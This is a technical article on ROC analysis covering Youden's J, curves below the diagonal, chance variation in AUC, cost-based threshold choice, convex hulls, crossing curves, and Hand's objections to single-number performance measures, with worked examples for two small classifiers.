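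On the graph, TPR/FPR is the slope of a straight line from (0, 0) to the classifier's point. The slope of the curve itself is a different likelihood ratio, the one that belongs to a particular score. Flach turns it into a probability:

P(positive | score) = slope / (slope + (1 − π)/π).

In the coarser version of classifier A, the segment for the three tied cases has a slope of 2. With equal classes, the formula gives 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, which matches the two positives among the three tied cases. When the slope is 1, the formula gives π, so a score at which the curve runs parallel to the diagonal leaves the odds unchanged. The curve may still be high above the diagonal at that point. In Flach's example of two normal distributions, a case that scores exactly 1, midway between the means, is equally typical of both classes. But a positive call at that threshold covers every score above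 1, so it multiplies the odds by .84/.16, or about 5.

### Height above the line

On the 45-degree line, the true positive rate (TPR) equals the false positive rate (FPR), so a point's vertical distance above the line is TPR − FPR. This is Youden's J, usually written as sensitivity + specificity − 1. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate imperfect tests and decide whether two of them really differ. J runs from −1 to 1 and, as Weisstein notes in *Youden's J Statistic*, equals 0 for any test with equal true and false positive rates.

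Classifier A has a J of .40 at threshold .50 and reaches its highest J, .60, at (.2, .8). Suppose another classifier labeled 60% of the cases in each class correctly and the other 40% by tossing a fair coin. It would catch .60 + .20 = .80 of the positives and wrongly flag .20 of the negatives, which are the rates at (.2, .8). Classifier A doesn't work this way, but we can interpret J as the share of cases that such a classifier would label without tossing the coin.

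For a classifier that outputs only labels, J also determines the area under the curve. The curve is two straight segments, from (0, 0) to the classifier's one point and from there to (1, 1), and the area under them is (1 + J)/2. Keeping only classifier A's labels at threshold .50 would therefore reduce its area from .80 to .70.

J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whatever the prevalence. Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that picking a threshold by J implicitly sets the relative cost of misses at one minus the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, a miss then counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. Under other costs, a point well above the line can do worse than calling every case negative, especially when positives are rare.

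### Below the line

A classifier below the line has a higher false-alarm rate than hit rate, so its J is negative. Its calls still carry information, because reversing them moves it above the line. For a classifier at (.6, .3), reversing every call turns the 70% of positives that it missed into hits and the 40% of negatives that it cleared into false alarms. The new point is (.4, .7), and J rises from −.3 to .3.

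Hamel's *Model Assessment with ROC Curves* explains this by the graph's symmetry along the diagonal, which is slightly misleading. A mirror image across the line would be at (.3, .6), with the same J but fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Reversing the calls instead rotates the point 180 degrees around the centre of the graph, (.5, .5). Reversing the order of all the scores does the same to the whole curve and changes the area from AUC to 1 − AUC, so classifier A's area would go from .80 to .20.

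#### Why a test curve may fall there

A curve often falls below the line because someone has chosen the wrong setting in the software. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two settings in the statistics program SPSS that can cause this: which class counts as positive, and whether high or low values point to it. In heart failure, for example, the blood marker NT-proBNP goes up, while the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, tends to go down. Applying the same direction to both will put one of their curves below the line. The paper also discusses a published comparison of eleven measures from electrocardiograms in which five of the areas were below .50. Some of the measures had low values where others had high ones, and changing the direction put their curves above the line.

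An area below .50 can arise by chance, so He and colleagues go too far in treating any such area as incorrect. If scores carry no information, about half of all test sets will give an area below .50 even when every setting is right. Even a classifier with a true area of .60 would have a measured area below .50 in roughly 30% of test sets with five cases per class.

Letting software choose the direction creates the opposite problem. By default, pROC, a package for the R programming language, sets the direction by comparing the medians of the two groups. pROC's *Frequently asked questions* advises users to fix the direction themselves when they resample or shuffle data, since areas from random data will otherwise average more than .50. With five cases per class, for example, worthless scores would have an average area of .66 if an analyst always reported the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC.

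The population may also have changed since training. If spammers learn which words a filter associates with ordinary mail and fill their messages with them, the filter may score spam below ordinary mail. More often, only part of the curve falls below the line. In *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers*, Omar and Ivrissimtzis (2019) fitted smooth curves to the results of classifiers that tell live faces from photographs held up to a camera. With photographs as the positive class, the fitted curve for a logistic regression classifier started above the line when the people in the test images had also appeared in the training images. When they had not, the curve started below the line, because at the strictest thresholds the classifier flagged live faces at a higher rate than photographs. Omar and Ivrissimtzis report that such dips near the ends of a curve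 are common in practice.

The remedy for a curve below the line depends on the cause. If a setting was wrong, correcting it gives an area as trustworthy as any other. If the population has changed, reversing the predictions may work for as long as the new pattern lasts. If the curve is low by chance, reversing the predictions will improve the result on this test set but not on the next one.

### How far can chance lift a curve?

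When the scores have the same distribution in both classes, the number of correctly ordered pairs, U, has a mean of n₊n₋/2 and a variance of n₊n₋(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/12, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test*. Dividing by the number of pairs gives an average area of .50 with a standard error of

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)].

For five cases per class this is √(11/300), or about .19. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the same value, since Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3 when the area is .50. Larger test sets leave chance much less room:

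| Cases in each class | Standard error with no discrimination | Area that chance reaches about 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .19 | .84 |
| 20 | .09 | .65 |
| 100 | .04 | .57 |
| 1,000 | .01 | .52 |

For classifier A we can count exactly how often chance would do as well. Five positives and five negatives can appear in 252 different orders, and if the scores carry no information, all of these are equally likely. Notes from McGill University use the same method for groups of three and five, which have 56 possible orders. Classifier A has five misordered pairs. There is one order with no misordered pairs, one with a single misordered pair, and then two, three, five and seven orders with two, three, four and five. That makes 19 orders at least as good as A's, so the one-sided p-value is 19/252, or .075. In other words, worthless scores would reach an area of .80 or more in one test set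 out of thirteen. (This is not the probability that classifier A is worthless, which also depends on how plausible it was to begin with.)

Classifier B has only four misordered pairs, and its p-value is 12/252, or .048. B therefore passes the conventional 5% test and A fails it, but this doesn't show that B works and A doesn't, because the difference between their areas is only a third of its standard error.

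A one-sided test is fair only if the analyst fixed the direction of the scores beforehand. An analyst who would have reversed a low curve must also count the equally extreme low areas, which doubles A's p-value to .15. In the table of critical values in The Island Geographer's *Mann Whitney U Test*, two groups of five differ significantly at the 5% level only if the smaller of the two pair counts is 2 or less, which requires an area of at least .92.

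Searching for a good result makes it even more likely that one will turn up by chance. Someone who tries ten unrelated and worthless classifiers on these ten cases has a 54% chance that at least one reaches an area of .80. Choosing the best threshold has a similar effect. Of the 252 orders, 45, or 18%, give a J of .60 or more at some point on the curve, so classifier A's best J is weak evidence by itself.

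### Curves with an area of .50 that are not on the line

Suppose a gland disease raises a hormone far above the healthy range in half of the patients and lowers it far below that range in the other half. If the hormone level is the score, half the positives score above every negative and half score below every negative. The curve goes up from (0, 0) to (0, .5), across to (1, .5) and up to (1, 1). The area is exactly .50, because a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative half the time.

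Yet a threshold just above the healthy range catches half the patients with no false alarms, so J is .5 there. The area is still one half because the patients with low levels cancel out the ones with high levels. Flach gives this kind of split as one way to reach an area of one half, and observes that there is nothing random about such a classifier. Calling both very high and very low levels positive would separate the classes perfectly, but no point on an ROC curve of the hormone level represents that rule, because each point uses a single threshold. The H-measure, Hand's proposed replacement for the area, is zero for the diagonal and above zero for this curve.

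The split can also be in the negatives. If half of them score above every positive and half below, the curve runs along the bottom to (.5, 0), up to (.5, 1) and then right to (1, 1). A low threshold correctly rules out half the negatives without missing a positive.

The area is also .50 when both classes have normal scores with the same mean but different spreads, say a standard deviation of 2 for the positives and 1 for the negatives. But at a threshold two units above the mean, the classifier flags 16% of the positives and 2.3% of the negatives, so a positive call multiplies the odds that a case is positive by about 7. The curve is above the 45-degree line in its left half and below it in its right half.

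This affects what a test against chance can establish. Under Hanley and McNeil's null hypothesis for the Wilcoxon test, the score is not a useful discriminator, which they equate with an area of .50. The hormone level has an area of .50 but is a useful discriminator. The pROC page recommends the same test for comparing an area with .50 and describes it as a comparison of medians, which is right only under further assumptions about the distributions. If three of five positives scored above every negative and the other two scored below every negative, the median positive would score above all the negatives, but the area would be only .60.

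The standard error of .19 likewise assumes identical distributions. With the hormone, the estimated area is the share of sampled patients whose levels are high, and its standard error for five patients is .22. In large samples with equal classes, a two-sided Wilcoxon test at the 5% level would wrongly reject the true area of .50 about 11% of the time. DeLong's standard error corrects this because it does not assume identical distributions. Even a well-calibrated test of the area cannot distinguish the hormone's curve from the diagonal, but a test based on the curve's greatest height above the diagonal can, given enough cases.

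## Which threshold is best, and when does one curve beat another?

The best threshold minimizes expected loss. It depends on the ROC curve, the prevalence, and how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If one classifier's curve is higher than another's everywhere, every user should prefer it. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the prevalence and the relative harm of the two errors for that user, and the classifier with the larger area under its curve may have the higher expected loss.

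### The expected cost of a threshold

Let π be the prevalence, C_miss the cost of missing a positive and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct calls cost nothing. A case is positive with probability π, and the classifier then misses it with probability 1 − TPR. It is negative with probability 1 − π, and the classifier then wrongly flags it with probability FPR. The expected cost per case is therefore

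π (1 − TPR) C_miss + (1 − π) FPR C_alarm.

Suppose 10% of cases are positive and a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, so we can set C_alarm = 1 and C_miss = 3. At a threshold of .58, classifier A has an FPR of .2 and a TPR of .8, so its expected cost is .1 × .2 × 3 + .9 × .2 = .24. At a threshold of .82, its FPR is 0 and its TPR is .4, so its expected cost is .1 × .6 × 3 = .18. The higher threshold misses three times as many positives, but it has a lower expected cost because it raises no false alarms among the 90% of cases that are negative.

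A test set can give a poor estimate of the prevalence in this formula. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) mentions a public data set of DNA sequences in which half the examples are positive, whereas real DNA has about one positive for every twenty negatives. The formula also assigns the same cost to every miss, although missing a large fraudulent payment costs more than missing a small one. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett) suggests weighting each case by its cost when such differences matter.

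### Equal-cost lines

Lowering the threshold adds hits and false alarms. Two points on the graph have the same expected cost if the extra hits at one of them save exactly as much as its extra false alarms cost:

π (TPR₂ − TPR₁) C_miss = (1 − π)(FPR₂ − FPR₁) C_alarm.

Rearranging this gives the slope of the line through the two points:

m = (TPR₂ − TPR₁)/(FPR₂ − FPR₁) = (1 − π) C_alarm / (π C_miss).

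The right-hand side depends only on the prevalence and the costs, so for a given user, points with equal expected cost lie on parallel lines of slope m. If such a line meets the left edge of the graph at height h, every point on it has expected cost π C_miss (1 − h), so higher lines have lower expected cost. To find the best threshold, we slide a line of slope m down from the top left until it touches the curve.

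With equal classes and equal costs, the slope is 1, and the line touches classifier A's curve at (.2, .8). This point also has the highest J, since J is the curve's height above the diagonal, which has slope 1. With a prevalence of 10% and misses three times as costly as false alarms, the slope is .9/(.1 × 3) = 3. The highest line of slope 3 that touches the curve does so at (0, .4), which gives the cost of .3 × (1 − .4) = .18 found above.

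| Slope m | PC(+) | Classifier A's best point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | below 1/3 | (0, .4) | .82 |
| between 1/2 and 2 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | (.2, .8) | .58 |
| below 1/2 | above 2/3 | (.6, 1) | .32 |

The second column expresses the slope on a scale from 0 to 1. Drummond and Holte's probability cost,

PC(+) = π C_miss / (π C_miss + (1 − π) C_alarm),

equals 1/(1 + m), so a slope of 3 corresponds to a PC(+) of .25. It is the share of the total cost that misses would account for if the classifier got every case wrong. When the classes are equally large, it reduces to the relative cost c = C_miss/(C_miss + C_alarm). Two users with the same PC(+) should choose the same threshold even if one has rare positives and expensive misses and the other has common positives and cheap misses.

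On a smooth curve, the slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of the score there, so the best threshold is the score whose likelihood ratio equals m. In Flach's example of two normal distributions, a slope of 1 puts the threshold at 1, midway between the means. A slope of 3 moves it to about 1.55, where the TPR is .67 and the FPR is .06. If the prevalence is 10%, a case scoring exactly at that threshold has a 25% chance of being positive. In general, the chance at the best threshold is C_alarm/(C_alarm + C_miss), or 1 − c. Someone with trustworthy probabilities can therefore flag every case whose probability is above 1 − c, without using the graph. This rule doesn't include prevalence because the probabilities already reflect it.

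Users seldom know their costs exactly, but a range is often enough to choose a threshold. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, negatives outnumber positives five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope is then between 5 × 10/250 = .2 and 5 × 20/200 = .5. Classifier A's best point is (.6, 1) throughout this range, so better cost estimates would not change the threshold. But if the slope could be anywhere from .5 to 3, the user would have to choose between (.2, .8) and (0, .4).

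Getting the threshold right can matter more than improving the classifier. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares credit-risk models on 6,517 applications. The best model, which combines several others, missed 364 defaults and declined 40 good applicants. Its strongest rival, a random forest, missed 370 and declined 44. If a missed default costs ten times as much as declining a good applicant, the better model reduces the total cost by less than 2%. At that cost ratio, every model's threshold was far from the one that would minimize its total cost, and the paper concludes that setting thresholds by explicit costs would help more than further work on model design.

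### The convex hull

Classifier A's curve has eleven points, but most of them, such as (.4, .8), are never the best choice. The ROC convex hull joins the points that are optimal for some combination of costs and prevalence. For classifier A, it runs from (0, 0) to (0, .4), then through (.2, .8) and (.6, 1) to (1, 1). Its two sloping segments have slopes of 2 and 1/2, which are the values in the table at which the best threshold changes.

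A point can lie below the hull even if no single threshold beats it on both error rates. Suppose a rival classifier is at (.1, .5). It has more hits than (0, .4) and fewer false alarms than (.2, .8). But the midpoint of those two points, (.1, .6), has the same false alarm rate as the rival and more hits, so its expected cost is lower. That cost is the average of the expected costs at the two points, so at least one of them always has a lower expected cost than the rival.

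A user can also reach the midpoint by tossing a fair coin for each case to choose between thresholds .82 and .58. Cases scoring above both thresholds are always classified as positive and those below both as negative, so the coin matters only for scores in between. The average FPR is (0 + .2)/2 = .1, and the average TPR is (.4 + .8)/2 = .6. By biasing the coin, the user can reach any other point on the segment, as Provost and Fawcett prove for hulls in general.

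Mixing thresholds never reduces the expected cost below that of the better threshold, but it helps when the user has to respect a limit. Suppose a clinic can accept a false positive rate of at most .40. Classifier A's best single threshold gives a TPR of .80. Tossing a fair coin for each patient to choose between thresholds .58 and .32 gives a TPR of .90 at an average FPR of .40, the same FPR as threshold .50. The drawback is that two patients with identical scores may receive different treatment because of the coin toss.

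On a small test set, the hull can also make a classifier look better than it is. Classifier A's area is .80 under its curve but .88 under the hull, partly because the hull passes over dents caused by one or two unlucky cases. Provost and Fawcett assume that the error rates are well estimated. With few cases, it is safer to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its misclassification cost on another.

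### When ignoring the classifier is cheaper

Calling every case negative costs π C_miss per case, and calling every case positive costs (1 − π) C_alarm. A classifier is worth using only if it costs less than both. Drummond and Holte use the term "operating range" for the conditions under which it does, and two slopes determine this range. For the point (.2, .8), the line from (0, 0) has a slope of 4 and the line to (1, 1) has a slope of .25. These slopes correspond to PC(+) values of .2 and .8. Outside that range, calling every case negative or every case positive costs less than using the classifier.

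The point (.2, .8) is well above the chance diagonal, yet it can be worse than calling every case negative. If prevalence is 5% and a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, PC(+) is about .14 and the expected cost at this point is .05 × .2 × 3 + .95 × .2 = .22. Calling every case negative has an expected cost of .05 × 3 = .15.

Raising the threshold to .82 lowers classifier A's cost to .09, so the classifier has a wider operating range when its threshold can vary than it has at any single threshold. On these ten cases it beats both blanket policies at every PC(+) between 0 and 1, because its two highest scores belong to positives and its two lowest to negatives. In a larger test set, some negatives would probably score near the top and some positives near the bottom, which would narrow the range.

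### Dominance

One curve dominates another if it is never lower and is higher somewhere. Anyone using the dominated classifier can switch to the other, pick a suitable threshold, and get at least as many hits with no more false alarms. The switch therefore never raises the expected cost, whatever the prevalence and the costs. Provost and Fawcett extend the argument to any measure that doesn't fall when hits increase and doesn't rise when false alarms increase. A dominating curve also has the larger area, but a larger area does not imply dominance.

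*Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) develops a statistical test of whether one model's curve dominates another's. Unlike the usual tests comparing areas under curves, it accounts for error from fitting the models as well as from having a limited number of test cases.

Dominance is an advantage only if the user can reset the threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that two classifiers with identical curves can differ in accuracy at the same threshold. For example, squaring classifier A's scores leaves its curve unchanged but reduces its accuracy at a threshold of .50 from 70% to 60%. The paper also warns that a classifier that dominates in a whole population may do worse than its rival in part of it. A hospital's best classifier overall could be less accurate than another for its oldest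 patients.

### Two curves that cross

Neither of our two classifiers dominates the other. Below a false positive rate of .2, classifier A catches .4 of the positives and classifier B only .2. At .2, classifier B's curve rises to 1, while classifier A's reaches only .8. B has the larger area, .84 against .80. The table gives each classifier's lowest expected cost when a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm:

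| Prevalence | PC(+) | Cost of A (best point) | Cost of B (best point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | .14 | .09 (0, .4) | .12 (0, .2) |
| 10% | .25 | .18 (0, .4) | .18 (.2, 1) |
| 20% | .43 | .28 (.2, .8) | .16 (.2, 1) |
| 50% | .75 | .30 (.6, 1) | .10 (.2, 1) |

Choosing B over A for its larger area would raise the cost by a third at a prevalence of 5% but cut it by two thirds at 50%. The two classifiers tie at a PC(+) of .25, because the line from A's point (0, .4) to B's point (.2, 1) has a slope of 3 and touches both curves. The tie is hard to spot on a ROC graph because it depends on this shared line, not on where the curves cross. Drummond and Holte's cost curves show it directly.

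Someone with both classifiers can use A when PC(+) is below .25 and B when it is above. The hull around both curves runs through (0, 0), (0, .4), (.2, 1) and (1, 1), and the area under it is .94, larger than the area under either curve. Provost and Fawcett propose this kind of hybrid for users who don't yet know their misclassification costs or expect them to change. Its misclassification cost is never higher than that of its better component, provided that the error rates measured on the test set are correct.

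#### A fixed number of cases

Many users can follow up only a limited number of cases, and which classifier is better can depend on that number. In another example from Provost and Fawcett, two classifiers rank 100 cases, half of them positive. The first identifies 20 of the positives, puts them at the top and orders the rest at random. The second identifies 20 of the negatives, puts them at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an area of .70. If the user follows up the top 30 cases, the first finds about 24 positives on average and the second about 19. The two are equally good at 50 cases, and at 70 the second is better, by about 44 to 39.

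Similarly, the model with the larger area can be the worse choice. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives an example with ten loan applicants, five of whom would repay, and a lender who can approve only three. The lender gets two repayers and a defaulter by using a model with an area of .80, but three repayers by using one with an area of .72.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports such a reversal between two flight-delay classifiers tuned by AI coding agents. Their areas, measured on a million test flights, are .7695 and .7471, with standard errors of only about .0005. The paper then considers a hypothetical team that receives a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and can review only some of them. With 5,000 reviews, the classifier with the larger area would catch 562 positives and the other would catch 603. At $100 per miss and $10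 per false alarm, choosing the classifier with the larger area would cost the team about $4,500 more a month. With more reviews, that classifier would catch more positives than the other, 1,351 to 1,287 with 20,000 reviews and 3,714 to 3,462 with 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that the flight data and the team's cases differ only in prevalence.

### How often do curves cross?

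In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) compared decision trees, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and bagging (which combines many trees) on ten public data sets. A single classifier dominated on only one of them, Vehicle, where bagging was best throughout. Provost and Fawcett later examined the curves from Bradley's comparison of algorithms on six medical data sets and found no dominating classifier on any of them.

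On some of the ten sets, the best method changed several times. For a set of satellite images, the hull had seven stretches from four classifiers. On a set of road images, naive Bayes was best for slopes below .38 and bagging was best above that.

We can learn little from this count about how often two particular curves cross. To dominate, a classifier had to beat every rival at every point, which becomes harder with each method added to the comparison. One classifier came close on two of the ten data sets. Sampling error can also make two estimated curves cross when the true ones do not. The researchers also left out data sets on which decision trees were at least 95% accurate, so the sample contained no very easy problems.

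Hand considers crossing curves a less serious problem with the area under the curve than its treatment of costs, but he gives a reason to expect them. Developers often improve a classifier in small steps and compare each version with the previous one. The two curves are then close together, so neither is likely to be higher at every false positive rate. Crossing matters less in such cases because similar curves usually lead to similar costs.

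The newer evidence consists of individual cases. He and colleagues discuss two electrocardiogram measures that both have an area of .74, although one is better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. Ratigan and Cowen (2024), in *The VOROS*, found crossing curves on all three data sets they tried. On a set of breast cancer measurements, the curves for logistic regression (area .993) and a random forest (.990) crossed, but both dominated naive Bayes. On breast ultrasound images, the curves of all three methods crossed. The random forest had the largest area there, .933 against .918 for logistic regression, but logistic regression did better when false alarms accounted for most of the potential cost.

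Ratigan and Cowen's third data set contains 284,807 card payments, of which 492 are fraudulent. They fitted two deliberately simple classifiers, each using a single variable, with areas of .795 and .853. The one with the smaller area has the lower expected cost when PC(+) is above about .78. At this data set's fraud rate of .17%, that happens only when a missed fraud costs more than about 2,100 times as much as a false alarm.

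## Why did Hand object to judging classifiers by one number?

Ranking classifiers by a single number requires deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hand complains that researchers usually decide this by habit, without asking how serious each error would be in the problem they are working on. He does not object to single numbers in principle, and proposed one, the H-measure, in 2009.

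### Two error rates and one ranking

For a given test set, two counts describe everything a classifier got wrong: its misses and its false alarms. A performance measure turns these into one number, and Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, trace the large number of competing measures to the many ways of doing so. Each of them loses some information. For example, classifier A has the same accuracy at four different thresholds:

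| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .82 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 30 | 3 |
| .65 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 21 | 12 |
| .50 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 12 | 21 |
| .32 | 0 | 3 | 70% | 3 | 30 |

The two rows have the same accuracy, but a doctor screening for a treatable cancer would want the bottom one, and someone filtering spam would want the top one.

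Drummond and Holte, who cite Hand's 1997 book among earlier criticisms of accuracy, extend the criticism to every scalar (single-valued) measure, including the AUC. When each of two classifiers is better on one kind of error, a scalar still ranks one above the other. Likewise, when whole curves are compared, areas of .80 for classifier A and .84 for classifier B do not show that A has a lower expected cost whenever PC(+) is below .25.

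A user who knows the prevalence and the costs doesn't need the lost information, because expected cost at a known PC(+) is the only number this user needs. The loss becomes a problem when someone has to choose a classifier before knowing the prevalence and costs, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos think is the usual situation. The harm from a misdiagnosis may depend on which treatments a clinic will have, and the risk a lender can accept may depend on interest rates. A researcher comparing methods for publication may have no particular clinic or lender in mind.

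Reporting both rates instead of one number doesn't fully solve this either, because the share of positive calls that are correct still depends on prevalence.

### Equal costs and other conventions

Most researchers have judged classifiers by their error rate, which is one minus accuracy. Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Jamain in which about 97% of the published results were error rates. The error rate treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which makes PC(+) equal to the prevalence. Another popular measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest J on the ROC curve. Like J, it weights each error in inverse proportion to the size of its class, which makes PC(+) equal to .5 in every problem. In 2009 Hand called both ways of weighting errors "almost certainly inappropriate", because researchers choose them for convenience rather than by considering how serious the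 errors are.

When both kinds of error count equally, a classifier that gives everyone the same label can score best, even if the classes are almost the same size. Suppose that between 45% and 49% of people are ill in every group a classifier can distinguish. As Hand and colleagues point out, calling everyone healthy then gives the lowest possible error rate, but it finds no one who is ill.

Hand had been making this case for some time. According to the summary of Hand (1997), *Construction and Assessment of Classification Rules*, the common measures of misclassification rate (a number) and ROC curve analysis (which uses a graph) "are rarely sufficient". Adams and Hand (2000), in *Improving the Practice of Classifier Performance Assessment*, took examples of poor practice from the literature, offered guidelines and proposed a new criterion. Hand (2001), in *Measuring Diagnostic Accuracy of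 Statistical Prediction Rules*, reviewed measures for methods that predict patients' diseases and stressed that the measure must match the objectives. None of the three summaries suggests that researchers should stop measuring performance with numbers.

### The illusion of progress

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) extended the criticism to the research field. Papers that introduce a new classification method tend to include a table in which it beats older ones. Hand argued that many of these advantages are too small to survive in practice, where populations and class definitions change and nobody knows the misclassification costs exactly. A review by Jamain and Hand found that most comparative studies had assumed equal costs. Hand objected that this assumption is arbitrary and probably seldom right. Even a correct cost ratio may not stay correct, since relative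 costs can change over time.

To show how small the advantages are, Hand picked ten data sets at random from a larger collection of published results. For each, he compared the best error rate in the literature with that of linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from the 1930s that separates classes with a weighted sum of the measurements. His baseline was the error rate from putting every case in the largest class. On every data set, the simple method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over that baseline.

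This result also depends on how one summarises it. On a set of image segments, linear discriminant analysis achieved 91% of the possible improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%. Hand credits Willi Sauerbrei with this point, and replies that small differences in error rate may disappear given the other uncertainties. Whether they do depends on the problem. The ten data sets were also tables of prepared measurements, so they provide little evidence about raw images or text, where neural networks have since outperformed simple methods by wide margins.

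Hand's evidence on changing populations comes from 92,258 unsecured loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a decision tree and a linear discriminant on alternate customers among the first 5,000, then applied both to the rest of that group and to alternate customers from there to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known how the first 5,000 had turned out until about that point. A comparison on those early customers would therefore have favoured the tree just as its lead was shrinking.

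One bank's loans can't show how often this happens. The comparison also needed a cost ratio, and Hand weighted errors in inverse proportion to class size. Because 8.86% of customers were in the "bad" class, accepting a bad customer counted about ten times as much as turning away a good one. Hand rejected this convention in his 2009 paper, and other weights might have moved the point at which the tree lost its lead.

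### Averaging over costs that may never arise

A researcher who doesn't know the costs can average over a range of them. In 2006 Hand thought this might be worthwhile when one can make only general statements about costs, and said the AUC can be regarded as one attempt to do it. But Niall Adams and Hand had pointed out in 1999, in *Comparing classifiers when the misallocation costs are uncertain*, that an average is only as relevant as the costs that go into it. According to the passage that Drummond and Holte quote, when two ROC curves cross, each classifier is better for some cost ratios. If the user knows that the actual ratio falls in the range where one classifier is better, then a measure "integrating over all possible values of the cost ratio would be worthless".

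Suppose a clinic knows that its PC(+) will always be between .05 and .20. Classifier A then has the lower expected cost in every situation the clinic will face. B has the larger area only because it performs better outside that range, so a more precise estimate of the two areas would only make the clinic more confident in wrongly choosing B.

Drummond and Holte use the passage to support their case against single-number measures in general, but its argument applies only to averages over costs that cannot arise. It does not rule out averaging over the costs that a user considers plausible. Adams and Hand later developed a way to compare classifiers that uses the user's beliefs about costs.

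### Which classifier wins at each cost ratio?

Adams and Hand first considered a graph they called a loss difference plot. Its horizontal axis is the relative cost of the two errors, from 0 to 1, and its vertical axis is the difference between the two classifiers' losses. Their discussion is almost entirely about costs, but Drummond and Holte show that multiplying each cost by its class's share of the cases also takes prevalence into account and makes the horizontal axis the same as PC(+).

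Adams and Hand rejected this plot because its heights have no fixed meaning. They assumed that a user knows only the ratio of the two costs. Costs of 2 and 1 have the same ratio as costs of 20 and 10, but the losses are ten times as large in the second case. Classifiers A and B show how this can distort a comparison. With equally large classes, A is cheaper at a PC(+) of .2, where a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, and B is cheaper at .5, where the costs are equal. The saving per case depends on which cost we hold fixed:

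| | Saving from using A at PC(+) = .2 | Saving from using B at PC(+) = .5 |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm always costs $1 | $0.025 | $0.10 |
| A miss always costs $1 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

B's advantage looks four times as large as A's in the first row and equal to it in the second, even though the classifiers and cost ratios are the same. The only result that doesn't change is which classifier has the lower cost.

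Adams and Hand therefore proposed the LC index instead, which keeps the horizontal axis and records only which classifier has the lower loss at each point. For our two classifiers, that is A from 0 to .25 and B from .25 to 1. Unlike a comparison of areas, the index shows when to choose each classifier, and it doesn't require exact costs.

#### Adding an expert's beliefs

People who know a field can often say roughly which cost ratios are likely, even if they can't give a single value. Adams and Hand suggested expressing this knowledge as a probability distribution along the horizontal axis. An expert might be sure that PC(+) lies between .1 and .5 and think .2 the most likely value. A simple way to draw this belief is as a triangle that rises from zero at .1 to a peak at .2 and falls back to zero at .5. Its base is .4, so its height must be 5 for the total area to be 1.

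The part to the left of the peak has an area of .1 × 5/2 = .25. Between .2 and .25 the height drops from 5 to about 4.17, which adds .05 × (5 + 4.17)/2 = .23. So about 48% of the weight is below .25, where A has the lower loss, and 52% is above it, where B does. The two classifiers are almost level on this comparison.

But the index ignores the size of each win. Drummond and Holte agree with Adams and Hand that nobody can work out absolute losses from a cost ratio alone, but they don't think this rules out measuring differences. They divide the expected cost by what the user would pay if the classifier got every case wrong. Multiplying both costs by ten then changes nothing. The last column of the next table uses their scale to show how much each stretch of the axis contributes to the average saving, given the expert's beliefs:

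| PC(+) | Expert's weight | Cheaper classifier | Contribution to average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 to .20 | 25% | A | .008 |
| .20 to .25 | 23% | A | .005 |
| .25 to .33 | 29% | B | .009 |
| .33 to .50 | 23% | B | .018 |

B's wins lower its average loss relative to A's by .027, while A's wins offset only .013 of that. B's average loss is .138 and A's is .152, so the expert should prefer B more strongly than the 52 to 48 split alone would justify. The two comparisons can also favor different classifiers. If the expert moves the peak of the triangle from .2 to .15, A has the lower loss over 55% of the weight, but B still has the lower average loss.

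Adams and Hand's reason for rejecting their plot still partly applies to Drummond and Holte's scale. An average on that scale gives the same weight to a saving of .01 at every PC(+), although the money involved may be much larger at some values than at others. A user who knows how these amounts vary should take that into account. Someone who knows only the ratio can't, and has to choose between counting wins and measuring them on a relative scale.

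### How far does Hand's objection go?

Hand did not object to all single-number measures. The extension of the AUC that Hand and Till proposed in 2001 was itself a scalar, and the 2006 paper still listed the AUC among the reasonable options. By 2009 Hand had decided that the AUC has a more basic fault, involving the cost distribution behind it, and proposed another scalar to replace it. Hand later placed the 1999 paper at an extreme because it had concentrated on the costs and ignored how they relate to the scores.

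Hand accepts in *Evaluating diagnostic tests* that some arbitrariness in choosing a measure is inevitable, but he considers the AUC faulty, not merely an arbitrary choice. In a passage from his 2012 review that he and colleagues quote, he writes that no measure is more right or wrong than the others, since "they simply measure different things". Different measures will therefore rank classifiers differently. Hand and colleagues ranked a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine on two public data sets by ten measures, and found that a method's position could change radically from one measure to the next.

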